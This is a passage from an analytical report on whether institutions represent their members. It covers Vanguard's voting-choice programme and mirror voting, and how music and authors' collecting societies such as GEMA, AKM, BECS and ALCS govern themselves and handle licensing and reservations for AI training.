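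Some regulators have suggested voting inactive savers' shares in the same proportions as active savers' shares, which would give the effect of full participation without persuading more people to take part. Under this default, savers with 2.8 percent of the money would decide how the fund votes all of it, and CoStar's plan would have failed. Brav and colleagues reasonably reject the idea because the active savers are probably not typical.

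Every flipped result went against Vanguard's vote, so letting savers choose weakens whichever side Vanguard is on. Six management proposals that Vanguard supported, including pay plans, passed but would have failed. Six shareholder proposals and two directors that Vanguard opposed lost but would have won.

This would have helped Tesla's board in 2024. Vanguard supported two shareholder proposals there, on majority voting and annual elections for directors, and both passed with about 53 percent. Brav and colleagues calculate that with full participation, both would have fallen just short of half. Their calculation has 36 percent of the shares leaving Vanguard's position, but the totals for that season in the paper's tables come to about 33 percent. At 33 percent, the proposal on annual elections would still have passed, with about 50.1 percent.

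None of the flipped proposals concerned social or environmental matters, because hardly any of those get close to half the vote. The 2025 human rights proposal at Microsoft, for example, got 26.3 percent. The Glass Lewis ESG guidelines generally favour more disclosure on human rights, so savers using that policy would probably have supported it. If Vanguard's funds cast a tenth of the votes, and all its savers took part and chose as participants did, support would have risen by 1.8 points, to about 28 percent.

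### Copying the other shareholders, or staying out

**Mirror voting** means casting a fund's shares in the same proportions as the other shareholders' votes. If the others split 60 to 40, so does the fund, which leaves the percentages unchanged. Very few investors choose this option. At Vanguard in 2026, it had about 1 percent of the participating money.

Mirroring transfers a fund's influence to the other shareholders who vote, although it can sound neutral. If Vanguard cast all of its CoStar shares in favour of the pay plan, support among the other shareholders must have been only 43.9 percent. Had Vanguard mirrored them, the plan would have lost by a wider margin than it does when all the savers choose.

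For AI proposals the effect is reversed, because the big index managers mostly vote no. Assuming again that the three largest cast a fifth of the votes at Netflix in 2024, all against the AI proposal, it would have passed if they had instead voted in the same proportions as the other shareholders. Whether this would represent their savers better depends on how closely savers' preferences match those of the hedge funds, company insiders and ISS clients who would cast much of the remaining votes.

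A fund that doesn't vote leaves the balance between yes and no the same as a fund that mirrors other shareholders' votes, but its shares don't count toward the quorum, the minimum number of shares that must take part for a meeting to be valid. If a company needs half its shares to take part and gets 60 percent, including 20 percentage points from index funds, the meeting fails if those funds stay away. In *Mirror Voting* (2026), Hu, Bishop and Partnoy estimate that about 3 percent of meetings would miss their quorum without index funds.

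American regulators are now encouraging managers to consider all of these options. According to Dechert's *SEC IM Director Shares Views on Proxy Voting*, Brian Daly, the head of the SEC's investment management division, suggested earlier in 2026 that managers of passive funds ask whether it fits their mandate to take positions on non-binding ("precatory") proposals, which include nearly all AI proposals.

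The SEC followed in early December with formal guidance, its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*. Under the guidance, a manager and a client with a passive strategy may agree that the manager won't vote, will only abstain, or will vote only on specified matters such as mergers and contested board elections. It also describes mirror and pass-through voting as alternatives to voting every share.

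Abstaining solves the quorum problem, because abstentions count as taking part, but it isn't always neutral. At companies like Tesla, which measure support as a percentage of all votes including abstentions, abstaining has the same effect as voting no. Tesla's 2024 proposal on majority voting won 53.1 percent with Vanguard's backing. Assuming Vanguard voted all its shares in favor, support would have been about 48.1 percent if it had mirrored other shareholders' votes, and about 43.5 percent if it had abstained.

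The guidance requires the client's informed consent, but the client is the fund itself, and the fund's board sets the limits of the manager's authority. An index fund could therefore stop voting on AI proposals without anyone asking its savers. Savers who supported the proposals and those who opposed them would both lose their votes, although Vanguard already wasn't voting in favor for those who supported them.

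### Content or apathetic?

In a survey Vanguard published in 2025, 66 percent of investors said they would take part in a voting programme offered through their retirement plan. In a 2026 Ipsos survey of 914 investors for Vanguard, 55 percent expressed strong interest in such programmes and 85 percent thought it important that managers consider their preferences. Yet the investors who take part hold only about 4 percent of the eligible money at Vanguard.

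Savers may be staying with the default because they are happy with it. Among savers in the eight funds who did choose a policy, those holding over a third of the money chose the default, and those holding another quarter chose the board-aligned policy, which results in nearly identical votes. People who dislike the default have the most reason to opt in, so those who didn't are likely to be even more satisfied with it.

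The alternative explanation is rational apathy, in which people don't bother to choose a policy because it takes more effort than saying yes to a survey. Small obstacles seem to matter a lot. By 2024 nearly 5 percent of invited savers with Vanguard accounts had taken part, but only 1.7 percent of those who held Vanguard funds through another broker and had to use a separate website. The gap may have other causes, such as greater interest in Vanguard among people who open accounts there. In March 2026 Vanguard moved sign-up for the second group to ProxyVote.com, which tens of millions of people already use to vote their own shares. If that group's participation jumps, inconvenience was probably holding it down.

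Even if apathy explains most of the inaction, the gap between Vanguard's votes and savers' preferences could be small. If everyone on the default would choose policies in the same proportions as participants did, the disagreement rates in the table, weighted by those proportions, imply that Vanguard's votes would differ from those of savers' chosen policies about 6 percent of the time overall and 9 percent on social proposals. This estimate assumes that each policy votes as the savers who chose it want, and the auditor votes show that this assumption is too favorable to the policies.

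The average hides how badly the default serves investors in Vanguard's ESG U.S. Stock ETF. The fund is for people who want to avoid certain industries, but by default Vanguard votes its shares under the same policy as its other funds. Investors who took part chose the Glass Lewis ESG policy for 80 percent of their money and Vanguard's for only 16 percent. If the fund's other savers agree with them, the default gives the wrong vote on about 38 percent of social proposals. Yet investors holding 95 percent of the fund's money took no part. Contentment with the default seems unlikely to be the main reason, since these savers had already gone out of their way to buy a fund with a social purpose.

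Vanguard could cheaply settle much of the question by showing a random sample of inactive savers the menu when they log in, with no option preselected, and asking them to pick one before continuing. If most picked Vanguard's own policy, the low uptake would look like consent. Vanguard would also need to ask them a plain question or two about AI, since otherwise a saver who wanted companies to report on it could only say so by also voting against long-serving auditors.

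## Whose votes count inside a collecting society?

Members of a collecting society adopt the rules under which it pays them. This gives creators more formal power than savers, who can at best pick another policy from a menu if they dislike how a fund votes. But the members with a full vote are usually a small and comparatively well-paid part of the people the society represents. Music societies provide the clearest evidence because they are old and large and have to publish their accounts.

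### From the licence fee to the royalty

A songwriter who joins a society hands over certain rights, such as the right to permit public performances and broadcasts. The society sells licences to bars, radio stations and streaming services, usually for its whole catalogue at once. It would be impractical for a songwriter to license every bar in Austria alone. The society collects the fees, deducts its costs, works out whose music the licensees played, and pays the creators under a distribution plan.

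The songwriter gives up a good deal of control in return. In 2025 AKM, Austria's society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, licensed every user who asked, according to its *Transparenzbericht 2025*. A member who objected to one of those users would have had no individual say in the decision.

AKM deducted 7.18 percent of its income from rights that year for running costs, then set aside 10 percent of the remainder for social and cultural purposes. Out of €1,000 in fees, it deducted about €72 and then €93, leaving about €835 for the composer, lyricist and publisher. AKM does not deduct running costs from income from live performances of "serious" music, meaning classical and contemporary concert music, and international agreements exempt online income from the social and cultural deduction.

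GEMA, the German counterpart, is about ten times larger. Its *Year 2025* reports income of €1.34 billion, a cost ratio of 14.1 percent and €1.15 billion left to distribute. Membership rose from 98,105 to 103,094 during the year.

All of these rules move money between members. A distribution plan has to set how much a minute of string quartet in a concert hall is worth relative to a minute of pop on the radio, and there is no neutral way to do that. The society also has to choose one plan, because it can't divide the same money under two.

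### Full members and everyone else

GEMA's full members vote in its general assembly. The others, called extraordinary members, elect delegates who also vote there. According to GEMA, at the 2026 assembly in Berlin, the extraordinary members met on Tuesday, the full members and delegates met in groups by profession on Wednesday, and the general assembly took place on Thursday.

To become a full member of GEMA, a creator has to earn above a set level for several years. Full members have historically made up about a twentieth of the membership and received well over half of the money GEMA pays its members. The requirements for delegates can be much lower. In 2026, a publishers' delegate had to work for a publisher that had belonged to GEMA for two years and had earned at least €50 in total over the two preceding calendar years. Delegates leave office when they become full members. Three publishers'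 delegates had just left for this reason, so the small publishers had to elect replacements.

Few members take part. *Long-overdue changes to GEMA's categorisation* (2026), a commentary by the techno organisation Rave The Planet, puts attendance at the 2026 assembly at around 1,200, just over 1 percent of the membership. If 5 percent of members are full members and everyone who came was a full member, turnout among full members was about 23 percent. The true figure could be lower, since some of those present must have been extraordinary members, or higher, since members could also vote online or send a proxy. VG Bild-Kunst, the German society for visual artists, also lets members vote electronically before the meeting, according to its *Erläuterung zur Tagesordnung* (2026). If a member does nothing, nobody votes in their place. This default gives management less voting power than in index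 funds, where the manager votes for everyone who is silent.

At the end of 2024, AKM had 811 full members and 28,211 people and firms entitled to royalties, or about 35 for every full member. The larger group can send delegates, who vote on some matters, such as the terms of the contract that transfers creators' rights to AKM. The assembly can make decisions if a tenth of the full members are present or represented, so in principle 82 members are enough, and 42 of them could pass an ordinary decision that affects nearly 30,000 people and firms.

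Changes to AKM's statutes are harder to pass because they need two-thirds of the votes cast in each of three chambers, which represent lyricists, composers and publishers. If 20 of the 82 voters were publishers, seven of them could block a change that the other 75 wanted. Each chamber, whatever its size, also fills four of the twelve seats on the executive board.

GEMA's supervisory board is similarly divided, though not equally. *Tagesordnung für die Versammlung der ordentlichen Mitglieder* (2026), the agenda for that year's assembly, lists six composers, four lyricists and five publishers, besides deputies.

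Such divisions keep publishers and songwriters from outvoting each other, but they do little to protect a composer of string quartets, who votes in the same chamber as the composers of pop songs and film scores.

American songwriters can join ASCAP or its main rival, BMI. ASCAP belongs to its members, who elect twelve writers and twelve publishers to the board, with votes weighted by royalties. BMI calls its songwriters affiliates and gives them no vote. Broadcasters founded BMI in 1939, and a group led by the private equity firm New Mountain Capital bought it in 2024. Songwriters who are unhappy with BMI can only leave, but that threat is more serious than it would be in Austria or Germany because they can join ASCAP instead.

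### Votes by head or by income

In a hypothetical society of 1,000 members, 50 earn €20,000 a year each and the other 950 earn €500 each. The table compares three ways of dividing the votes among them.

| Rule | Votes held by the 50 high earners | Votes held by the other 950 |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 5% | 95% |
| Votes in proportion to income | 68% | 32% |
| One vote for each high earner, five delegates for the rest | 91% | 9% |

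When a collecting society gives full votes only to members above an earnings threshold and has a few delegates represent the rest, small earners can have much less power than if votes were strictly weighted by income. The threshold rule looks milder than strict weighting because each full member has one vote regardless of earnings. How much power small earners lose in a real society depends mostly on the number of delegates.

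One argument for weighting votes is that high earners have more at stake. A change that moves everyone's royalties by 5 percent is worth €1,000 a year to a high earner in this society and €25 to a low earner, so rational apathy should be more common among low earners. High earners' music is also a large part of why bars and broadcasters need a licence, and if they left, the catalogue would be worth less to everyone who stayed. With one vote each, thousands of people who registered a song once and forgot about it could decide how professionals are paid, if someone organised them.

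One argument against weighting votes by royalties is that faithful representation concerns people rather than money. A more specific problem is that the voters write the distribution plan, which affects members' royalties. A vote can therefore reduce a composer's royalties, whereas a vote at an annual meeting doesn't reduce a shareholder's number of shares. If votes depend on royalties, the winners of one vote start the next with an advantage.

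Income is also a weaker guide to members' stakes when the society decides whether to permit a new use at all, as with AI training. A beginner with forty years of work ahead may have more to lose than an established writer near retirement. Weighting votes by income therefore seems easier to defend for questions about the society's running costs than for questions about its mandate.

### What European law requires

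*Directive 2014/26/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) sets minimum standards for collecting societies in the European Union. All members have a right to vote, but a country may allow restrictions based on how long someone has belonged or how much they have earned, provided these are "fair and proportionate". Members must meet at least once a year and decide on matters such as appointing directors and the general policies on distributing money and on deductions. The different categories of members must also have "fair and balanced" representation.

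Countries can let an assembly of delegates, elected at least every four years, replace the general assembly. A member may appoint a proxy, but the appointment lasts for one assembly and the proxy must vote as instructed. These limits on proxies are stricter than any that apply to fund managers and proxy advisors.

Creators must also be able to leave. They can withdraw any category of rights or type of work on no more than six months' notice, although the society may delay the withdrawal until the end of its financial year. When they join, they must consent separately to each category of rights that the society will manage, with a written or similar record of that consent. On paper, creators can therefore decide much of the mandate in parts. A composer could keep performing rights with the society and take back online rights.

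The right to withdraw from a collecting society is harder to use in practice. WIPO's handbook discusses collecting societies as natural monopolies, because one organisation with the whole catalogue can usually serve creators and users more cheaply than several with parts of it. A German composer who left GEMA would need a foreign society or a commercial agent to collect royalties from German concert halls. The right is probably most useful to big publishers, which can license streaming services themselves.

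The voting rules have a larger gap because they protect "members", and each society sets its own membership requirements. Those requirements only have to be objective, transparent and non-discriminatory. Creators who have a contract with the society but don't meet them are guaranteed much less, mainly electronic communication, certain information and a way to complain. Countries may give these creators more, which could include a part in decisions, according to the directive's preamble. AKM's delegates are an example. A society could satisfy most of the directive's rules on assemblies while the great majority of the people it pays have no vote of their own.

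The preamble also allows creators to accept later changes to their contracts by tacit agreement, where national law permits it. A composer who gave specific consent on joining may therefore find years later that, by not objecting, they have extended the society's mandate.

Several countries, including Spain, missed the 2016 deadline for putting the directive into national law. The European Commission reviewed the directive in 2021 and found that transparency and governance had broadly improved, though unevenly across countries. The annual reports that the directive requires give creators detailed financial information, such as what GEMA paid to each large foreign society. They don't have to include turnout or the number of people with a full vote, which a creator would need to judge whether an assembly represents them. AKM goes beyond the minimum by publishing membership counts, which make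 this easier to judge.

### GEMA and contemporary music

GEMA's recent dispute over cultural funding concerned both money and votes. Under German law, collecting societies should support culturally significant works. Brandhorst (2025), writing before the reform, described two main ways GEMA did this. It gave certain works a higher rating when it distributed fees, and it added supplements to members' royalties through "evaluation procedures". Some members benefited from both. The system depended on an old German distinction between E-Musik, or "serious" music, and U-Musik, or entertainment music.

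The fund is worth about €50 million a year, according to GEMA (2026), and E-Musik received a fixed share of roughly 30 percent. The reform removes the distinction between E-Musik and other music. Under the new rules, 70 percent of the money will supplement the royalties of all members who reach certain thresholds, and 30 percent will go to targeted support open to every genre. Up to a third of that support is reserved for live performances of contemporary classical music, so the guaranteed amount for this music falls from about €15 million to at most €5 million. Its composers can also receive money from the rest of the fund.

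The boards argued that a few members received very large sums every year while many received little or nothing. They also worried that foreign musicians, whose royalties help pay for the fund, would stop accepting the deduction. Duderstädt, arguing for GEMA in *Von Partitur bis Punk*, wrote that the aim was to preserve solidarity and keep members willing to fund the system. Some composers agreed. Haage (2025), who had written for string quartet, a public broadcaster's vocal ensemble and the band Rainbirds, complained that the system kept classifying all this work as entertainment.

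The strongest opposition came from people who train young composers. On 2 March 2026 the Rektorenkonferenz der deutschen Musikhochschulen, which represents Germany's music universities, sent GEMA its second open letter in about a year. The rectors argued that the cut would force most full-time composers of concert music to treat composing as a sideline. They also warned about voting rights, arguing that even established composers in the field struggled to qualify for full membership and that still fewer would qualify after the reform, eventually leaving the field with almost no say in the society's decisions.

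Suppose, for example, that concert composers hold 30 of 100 votes and a change needs a two-thirds majority. They need four allies to block it. If ten of them retire and nobody from the next generation earns enough to replace them, they hold 20 of 90 votes and need 11 allies. The other members could then make further cuts more easily, even if nobody had changed their mind. The rectors gave no figures for how many composers would fail to qualify, so their prediction is plausible but unmeasured.

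The dispute also showed how much influence the boards have before anyone votes. In the summer of 2025, Oeller (2025), the deputy chair of GEMA's executive board, replied to proposals from the contemporary composers. He wrote that proposals outside the boards' guidelines were not rejected, but that composers should not expect the boards' own motion to include them. The supervisory board would decide. Members can submit competing motions if enough full members and delegates sign them, and they submitted many, including an alternative plan from the concert composers' group in the German composers' association. One group's motion, *Hauptantrag auf Absetzung des Antrags von Aufsichtsrat und Vorstand* (GEMA, 2026), asked the assembly to drop or postpone the boards' motion because GEMA had allegedly violated members' information rights. The rectors also wrote that GEMA had not properly answered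 members who asked for reliable calculations of what they would lose. GEMA says it held forums, collected feedback and published simulation results throughout.

The critics seem to have won some concessions. In one motion, GEMA's *Änderungsantrag zum Antrag des Vorstands und Aufsichtsrats „Neue Kulturförderung“ zur Förderkommission* (2026), members objected that the assembly would not elect the commission that designs the new support. In the version the members adopted, the assembly elects the commission every three years, and one composer and one publisher on it must specialise in contemporary art music. GEMA's *Antragsänderung zu TOP 15* (2026) shows that the boards were still revising their motion shortly before the meeting.

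The reform passed on 7 May 2026 with the required two-thirds majority. The old procedures run until 2028, with shrinking funds for E-Musik. GEMA will provide money for hardship cases in 2029, and the 2030 assembly will vote on whether to revise the rules. Until then, supervisory board resolutions set many of the details, so the board can adjust them quickly without returning to the members.

The reform may well be an improvement under the delegate standard. Concert composers are a small minority, and most members probably prefer a fund that is open to their own music. But a meeting of roughly 1,200 people can't establish what 103,000 members prefer, and GEMA has not published a survey of a random sample of members. The rectors made a trustee's argument that the law protects concert music because the market does not. If so, the wishes of a majority who write other kinds of music are irrelevant.

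### When voters share out other people's money

Members' approval doesn't always make a payment legitimate. VG Wort, the German society for authors and publishers of texts, collects levies that compensate authors for private copying, among other income. For decades, it paid publishers a fixed share of this income, up to half, under a distribution plan its members had approved. Publishers made up three of the society's six professional groups.

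In a suit brought by Martin Vogel, a scholarly author, the Federal Court of Justice ruled on 21 April 2016 that VG Wort could not give publishers a flat share of the money it collected. A collecting society holds that money in trust and may pay it only to those whose rights or claims produced it. Those claims belonged to the authors unless they had validly transferred them to their publishers. A majority vote that included publishers could not redirect the authors' money to them.

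VG Wort then had to reclaim several years' payments from publishers. It is less clear whether the ruling matched what authors wanted, because some waived their refunds to spare their publishers. In late 2016 the German parliament let authors agree to share such income with publishers, and a 2021 reform gave publishers a share again, normally up to a third. Still, the assembly had left the old rule in place for decades until one determined author overturned it through a lawsuit. Rational apathy probably kept most other authors from suing.

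The problem at SGAE, the main Spanish society for authors and composers, was alleged fraud. In June 2017 police arrested 18 people in an investigation of a scheme known as *la rueda*, "the wheel". Investigators suspected that members had registered slight rearrangements of out-of-copyright music as new works. Television channels then played them in the small hours, when hardly anyone was watching, and each broadcast earned royalties. Some of this money went to publishing companies owned by the broadcasters.

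SGAE gave members more votes if they earned more, so royalties from night-time television could increase a member's influence over the rules for paying them. CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, expelled SGAE for a year in May 2019, partly over its governance and how it treated these royalties.

A society that weights votes by income could reduce this risk by capping the votes anyone can earn from a single broadcaster or time of day. It could also base votes on average income over several years, although that would make newcomers wait longer for a say.

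## Have collecting societies followed their members on AI?

Collecting societies have had to act on AI under mandates written for photocopiers, concerts and radio. Several have also surveyed their members. Comparing the survey results with what the societies then did gives a rough idea of how far they departed from their members' preferences. However, societies ran or paid for the largest surveys, and the results depend heavily on how the questions were worded.

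### What creators say they want

The British authors' society ALCS emailed its members a questionnaire in the summer of 2024 and also promoted it on social media. *A Brave New World?*, ALCS's report on the survey, counts 13,574 replies, equal to about 11 percent of the 123,423 members it had that spring (*Review of the Year 2024-2025*, 2025). ALCS ran the survey partly to learn what members thought of two possible licences. One would let people use members' works in prompts, the instructions a user gives an AI tool, and the other would let developers train AI on those works.

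When ALCS asked members directly whether they would support a licence for AI training, 48 percent said yes, 17 percent said no and 35 percent weren't sure. The well-known result, that 81 percent would welcome a collective scheme, comes from a question about whether writers would want to take part if ALCS managed to secure compensation for AI training where individual licensing wasn't viable. Respondents were therefore considering a scheme in which ALCS had already won the money. The report's summary includes the 81 percent, but the answers to the direct question appear only in the tables at the back.

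At least 4,511 people, or 41 percent of those who would join the scheme, did not say yes to the training licence. These answers can be consistent, because a writer can oppose AI training and still want payment if it happens anyway. One respondent wrote that payment could only be "compensation for theft, not an implied retrospective licence". But ALCS later told members that 81 percent of them "support collective licensing for AI", which is a stronger claim than the survey justifies.

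The research firm Goldmedia surveyed members of GEMA and its French counterpart, SACEM, for the two societies in autumn 2023. Goldmedia's *AI and Music* reports 15,073 replies, 5,696 of them from Germany. GEMA then had more than 90,000 members, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Generative AI music market to be worth $3bn by 2028*, so about 6 percent replied. The societies' chief executives wrote that the high level of participation showed how concerned creators were. But with a 6 percent response rate, it is at least as plausible that worried members were the most likely to reply.

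| Survey and question | Yes or agree | No or disagree | Undecided or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCS: join a scheme if ALCS secures payment for training | 81% | 5% | 14% |
| ALCS: support a licence for training | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| ALCS: support a licence for prompts | 54% | 10% | 36% |
| Goldmedia: developers must ask copyright holders for permission | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| Goldmedia: copyright holders must benefit financially | 90% | 4% | 4% |

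Nearly all the German and French composers wanted developers to ask permission, but the survey question didn't specify whose. Some composers may want a personal veto over every deal, while others may be satisfied if developers have to ask GEMA, which could then agree without consulting anyone. None of the survey's five headline demands concerned refusing AI use altogether.

Surveys by other organisations also find that writers want consent and payment. In the Authors Guild's *Survey Reveals 90 Percent of Writers Believe Authors Should Be Compensated*, 65 percent of the American writers surveyed supported a collective licensing system. In the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, novelists also call for informed consent and fair payment. The university has no licences to sell, so its survey is a useful check on the societies' own research.

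According to WritersServices, the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, surveyed 787 members in 2024 and found that a third of translators had lost work to AI. In *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators* (2024), the union calls for collective licensing and urges members to vote that they do not consent to AI developers using their works. The two positions are compatible if the refusal applies only until there is an acceptable deal.

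None of this shows how many creators would refuse at any price. The closest figure is the 17 percent who told ALCS they would not support a training licence. If the undecided split the same way as everyone else, about a quarter of respondents would be against it. The share among all members could be higher or lower. Self-Publishing Advice points out that ALCS's business is collecting licence fees, so writers who answer its surveys are likely to be interested in licensing.

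MIT Press, an academic publisher, asked authors whether and under what conditions they would support licensing their work for AI training, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI* (2025). For a collecting society that has to negotiate terms, knowing those conditions is more useful than knowing what percentage of authors support licensing.

The British government's open consultation, in which 88 percent supported licensing, is even weaker evidence of what members want. MLex's *UK AI copyright consultation shows vast majority want licenses in all cases* (2025) reports 10,112 online responses, and ALCS had joined a campaign that helped its members write theirs.

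### Reserving the right to say no

The societies' first step on AI was to object. A 2019 European Union directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections), unless the rights holder has reserved the right to refuse. Developers have relied on this exception to train models without permission. Reserving this right is often called an "opt-out", but it only opts a work out of the legal exception. Creators who want to leave their society's AI licence must do so separately.

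SACEM announced a reservation for its whole repertoire on 12 October 2023. According to a leaflet by Sacem (2025), it based the reservation on the rights it already held. The announcement came 18 days before Goldmedia's survey opened, so the survey can't have informed it. Sabam (2023), the Belgian society, decided on a reservation two months later "in the interest and on behalf of" the people it represents.

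SACEM was willing to let AI developers use its music, and its statement reserving rights invited them to negotiate. Wolters Kluwer's *AI data mining* interprets the reservation as a way to recreate an exclusive right that SACEM could then license. The article questions whether members gave SACEM the power to make this reservation simply by accepting its rules, and suggests that SACEM may need their specific authorisation before it sells AI licences. Without that step, a composer who wanted to refuse would have lost the chance to do so.

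Regulators don't always assume that a collecting society's older mandate lets it declare reservations. In Austria, the supervisory authority refused to extend one society's permit to cover this, and the society appealed, according to CMS's *Austria*.

GEMA has a stronger basis for declaring reservations against text and data mining. Its *Berechtigungsvertrag*, the contract each member signs, states that the reproduction rights members transfer include the power to declare these reservations. GEMA's assembly approves changes to the contract and adopted a reworded version in May 2025. GEMA's *Text and data mining* dates the reservation to when the German law took effect.

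Even without a vote, these reservations probably misrepresented few members. A reservation requires developers to ask permission, which helps both composers who want to refuse AI use and those who want to charge for it. It works against only the few who would let developers train for free, and just 5 percent of Goldmedia's respondents disagreed that permission was necessary. The society faces a harder decision when a developer asks for permission.

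### A vote at BECS

The British Equity Collecting Society (BECS) collects money for actors and other performers in film and television. It has more than 30,000 members, according to its *Promoting and Managing Performers’ Audio-Visual Rights*. Unlike SACEM, BECS asked its members to extend its mandate before it reserved their rights.

BECS's *Notice of the Annual General Meeting of British Equity Collecting Society Limited* (2025) set out the changes for a meeting on 2 December 2025. All members could vote, in person or by proxy, with no earnings threshold like the one that limits full membership at GEMA. The new mandate let BECS license AI uses as well as forbid them. Members passed it "overwhelmingly", according to BECS's *Artificial Intelligence*, which does not give the vote count or turnout.

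The turnout could have been very small. The articles put to the same meeting set the quorum at 25 people. British companies change their articles by special resolution, which requires three-quarters of the votes cast, so 19 people could pass a change of this kind for more than 30,000 performers.

BECS also lets members opt out individually, regardless of who attended the meeting. Under the new Article 12.5, a performer can withdraw only their AI rights and leave the rest with BECS. The change never took effect for anyone who wrote to opt out within 30 days of the vote. Performers who write later can still withdraw, but BECS has up to six months to act, and any licence it has already granted stays in force.

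Those 30 days ended on 1 January, and BECS's *Articles of Association* shows that the office was closed from 24 December to 2 January. BECS emailed every member and told those who were happy with the change that they didn't need to do anything. As with voting choice at Vanguard, members' silence doesn't show whether they agreed.

BECS's procedure is still the best among the societies here that apply AI terms to silent members. The vote gave BECS an explicit mandate, and the right to withdraw protects members who disagree with the decision of a meeting that may have been unrepresentative. BECS could easily have improved the evidence by publishing the number of votes and withdrawals.

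### Selling licences and going to court

GEMA moved from reserving rights to licensing them faster than most collecting societies. In September 2024 it published a licence model that charges developers for training, generating music and later commercial use of the output. It then adopted an "AI charter" and sued OpenAI and the music generator Suno.

GEMA has so far won both its cases against AI companies. In November 2025 the regional court in Munich held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that the exception for text and data mining didn't cover this. OpenAI's appeal is pending. On 31 July 2026 the same court largely sided with GEMA against Suno in a case about six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno admitted using "Forever Young" during development. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reports that Suno must pay damages, but according to *KI-Urteil* (2026),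 the court has not finally settled any payment and the judgment is not yet final.

Members mostly heard about this strategy after the boards had begun it. In the agenda for the 2025 assembly, GEMA presented the licence model, the charter and the lawsuits as work already under way and offered a panel discussion on them. The headings for motions covered the members' contract, the statutes, the distribution plan and cultural funding, but not AI. Most members would probably have backed the lawsuits, since 90 percent of the survey's respondents wanted both permission and payment. Their support for the licence model is less clear, because the survey hadn't asked about its prices and conditions, which affect members who would rather refuse permission.

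A GEMA member who wants to refuse has to act in time. The contract also transfers rights in types of use that were unknown when the member signed. GEMA must announce that it plans to license such a use, and the member then has three months to revoke the right. Other changes to the scope of GEMA's rights need the member's consent, but three months of silence count as consent. GEMA used to announce both in its members' magazine, with a notice on the cover. In 2025 the assembly moved the announcements to GEMA's online portal or email, with post for members it can't reach electronically. Messages will arrive sooner, but it is less clear whether members will be more likely to read them.

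Members can also exclude particular uses from the contract, but it is uncertain how well this works for AI. The data mining clause is part of the general reproduction right, which composers also need for recordings and streaming. If members could only withdraw that whole right, they would have to give up ordinary royalties to keep their music out of a model. BECS avoided this problem by treating AI rights as a separate item.

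The visual artists' society VG Bild-Kunst put AI licensing to its members' assembly in July 2024. A motion for film authors, VG Bild-Kunst's *Antrag 14* (2024), proposed adding the right to license works for training language models. Members who wanted no collective licensing could decline the change to their own contract or recall the rights later. VG Bild-Kunst's *Antrag 9* proposed applying the change to only one professional group if the assembly rejected a broader version of the mandate. Splitting the decision by group is sensible because each rule then has to cover a narrower range of wishes, and sculptors and camera operators may well feel differently about AI.

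The British training licence matches the surveys most closely. CLA has said that it will be opt-in, and 91 percent of ALCS's respondents wanted developers to ask before using their work. An opt-in licence includes only those who want it, so it would leave out anyone whose views the 81 percent question misrepresented. But the licence began with publishers. Tom West, head of the publishers' society PLS, described an initial consultation with them in 2024, according to The Express Tribune's *With a collective licence, UK authors get a slice* (2025). ALCS had only surveyed its authors, and authors and publishers may disagree about how to divide the fee.

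ALCS was less careful about prompts. It said it had responded to the 81 percent by working with CLA to extend workplace licences so that staff could put licensed works into AI tools. But the 81 percent had answered a question about training, and only 54 percent said yes to the one about prompts. The extension probably does authors little harm compared with training, which may explain why ALCS didn't wait for clearer support.

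Australia's Copyright Agency made a similar change to its business licence after consulting members. The agency's *AI and copyright* now describes possible licences for developing models and for letting AI systems look up trusted texts. Taking part would be voluntary and non-exclusive, so members could still make their own deals. The agency also plans restrictions on AI outputs that compete with members' own products. It says it will ask members whether they are interested.

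| Society and action | How members took part | If a member does nothing | Can a member refuse only AI use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACEM: reservation, 2023 | It relied on existing rights and cited no vote | Included | Disputed |
| GEMA: reservation | Full members and delegates approved the contract that allows it | Included | Perhaps; members can exclude some uses |
| GEMA: licence model and lawsuits, from 2024 | The boards reported to the assembly | Included in licences | Perhaps, as above |
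| VG Bild-Kunst: motions on AI rights, 2024 | Assembly vote, with online voting in advance | Included | Yes |
| ALCS, PLS and CLA: training licence, announced 2025 | ALCS surveyed authors and PLS consulted publishers | Left out | Yes |
| Copyright Agency: AI licences in development | Consultation | Left out | Yes |
| BECS: reservation and licensing mandate, 2025 | Vote open to all members | Included | Yes |

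Societies that involved their members in a decision generally also let them refuse AI use separately. SACEM and GEMA acted earliest, and their members have the least certain means of opting out of the society's decision.

### Partial repertoires and delay

Many societies want developers to use an opt-in system, but they apply an opt-out system to their own members. ADAGP (2023), the French society for visual artists, openly argues for this. It wants only the works of artists who have expressly agreed to be available for training. But because it thinks individual opt-in would be impractical, it suggests that societies license entire repertoires and leave out the artists who object. VG Bild-Kunst likewise argued in *Antrag 11* (2024) that only a collective licence makes sense for this kind of use.

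The economic argument is that a licence covering only part of a society's repertoire sells for little. Suppose a developer gains £10 from training on each novel, and checking the rights and negotiating the contract costs £300,000 however many novels the deal covers. The deal is then worth making only if it covers more than 30,000 novels.

| Novels in the licence | Value to the developer | Left after fixed costs | Left per novel |
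|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | £1,000,000 | £700,000 | £7.00 |
| 48,000 | £480,000 | £180,000 | £3.75 |
| 20,000 | £200,000 | Nothing, so no deal | – |

If only the 48 percent who support a training licence sign up, each can earn at most about half as much as they could from a full repertoire. If most of them fail to sign out of inertia, there is no licence, and every author who wanted one loses out. Counting mismatches therefore understates the harm inertia does under opt-in.

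The argument for including members who haven't replied is stronger for look-up licences than for training licences, though training is harder to undo. A radio station needs permission for nearly every song because it can't predict what it will want to play, so gaps in the repertoire are a serious nuisance. An AI system that looks up books when people ask about them has a similar problem, because a reader might ask about any title. A developer training a model can usually leave out the missing novels and use the rest. The British and Australian voluntary licences will be a good test. If developers buy them at reasonable prices, societies will have much less reason to include members who haven't replied.

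Societies also reply that delay costs members money. A society that spends two years consulting might find that developers have already trained on everything they wanted. Of the 1,046 writers in the ALCS survey who believed that developers had trained on their work, only 73 said that they or their publisher had agreed to it. Some societies already sell AI licences. VG Wort extended its licence for companies to some AI uses in 2024, and Sweden's music society STIM launched a licence for training music models in 2025.

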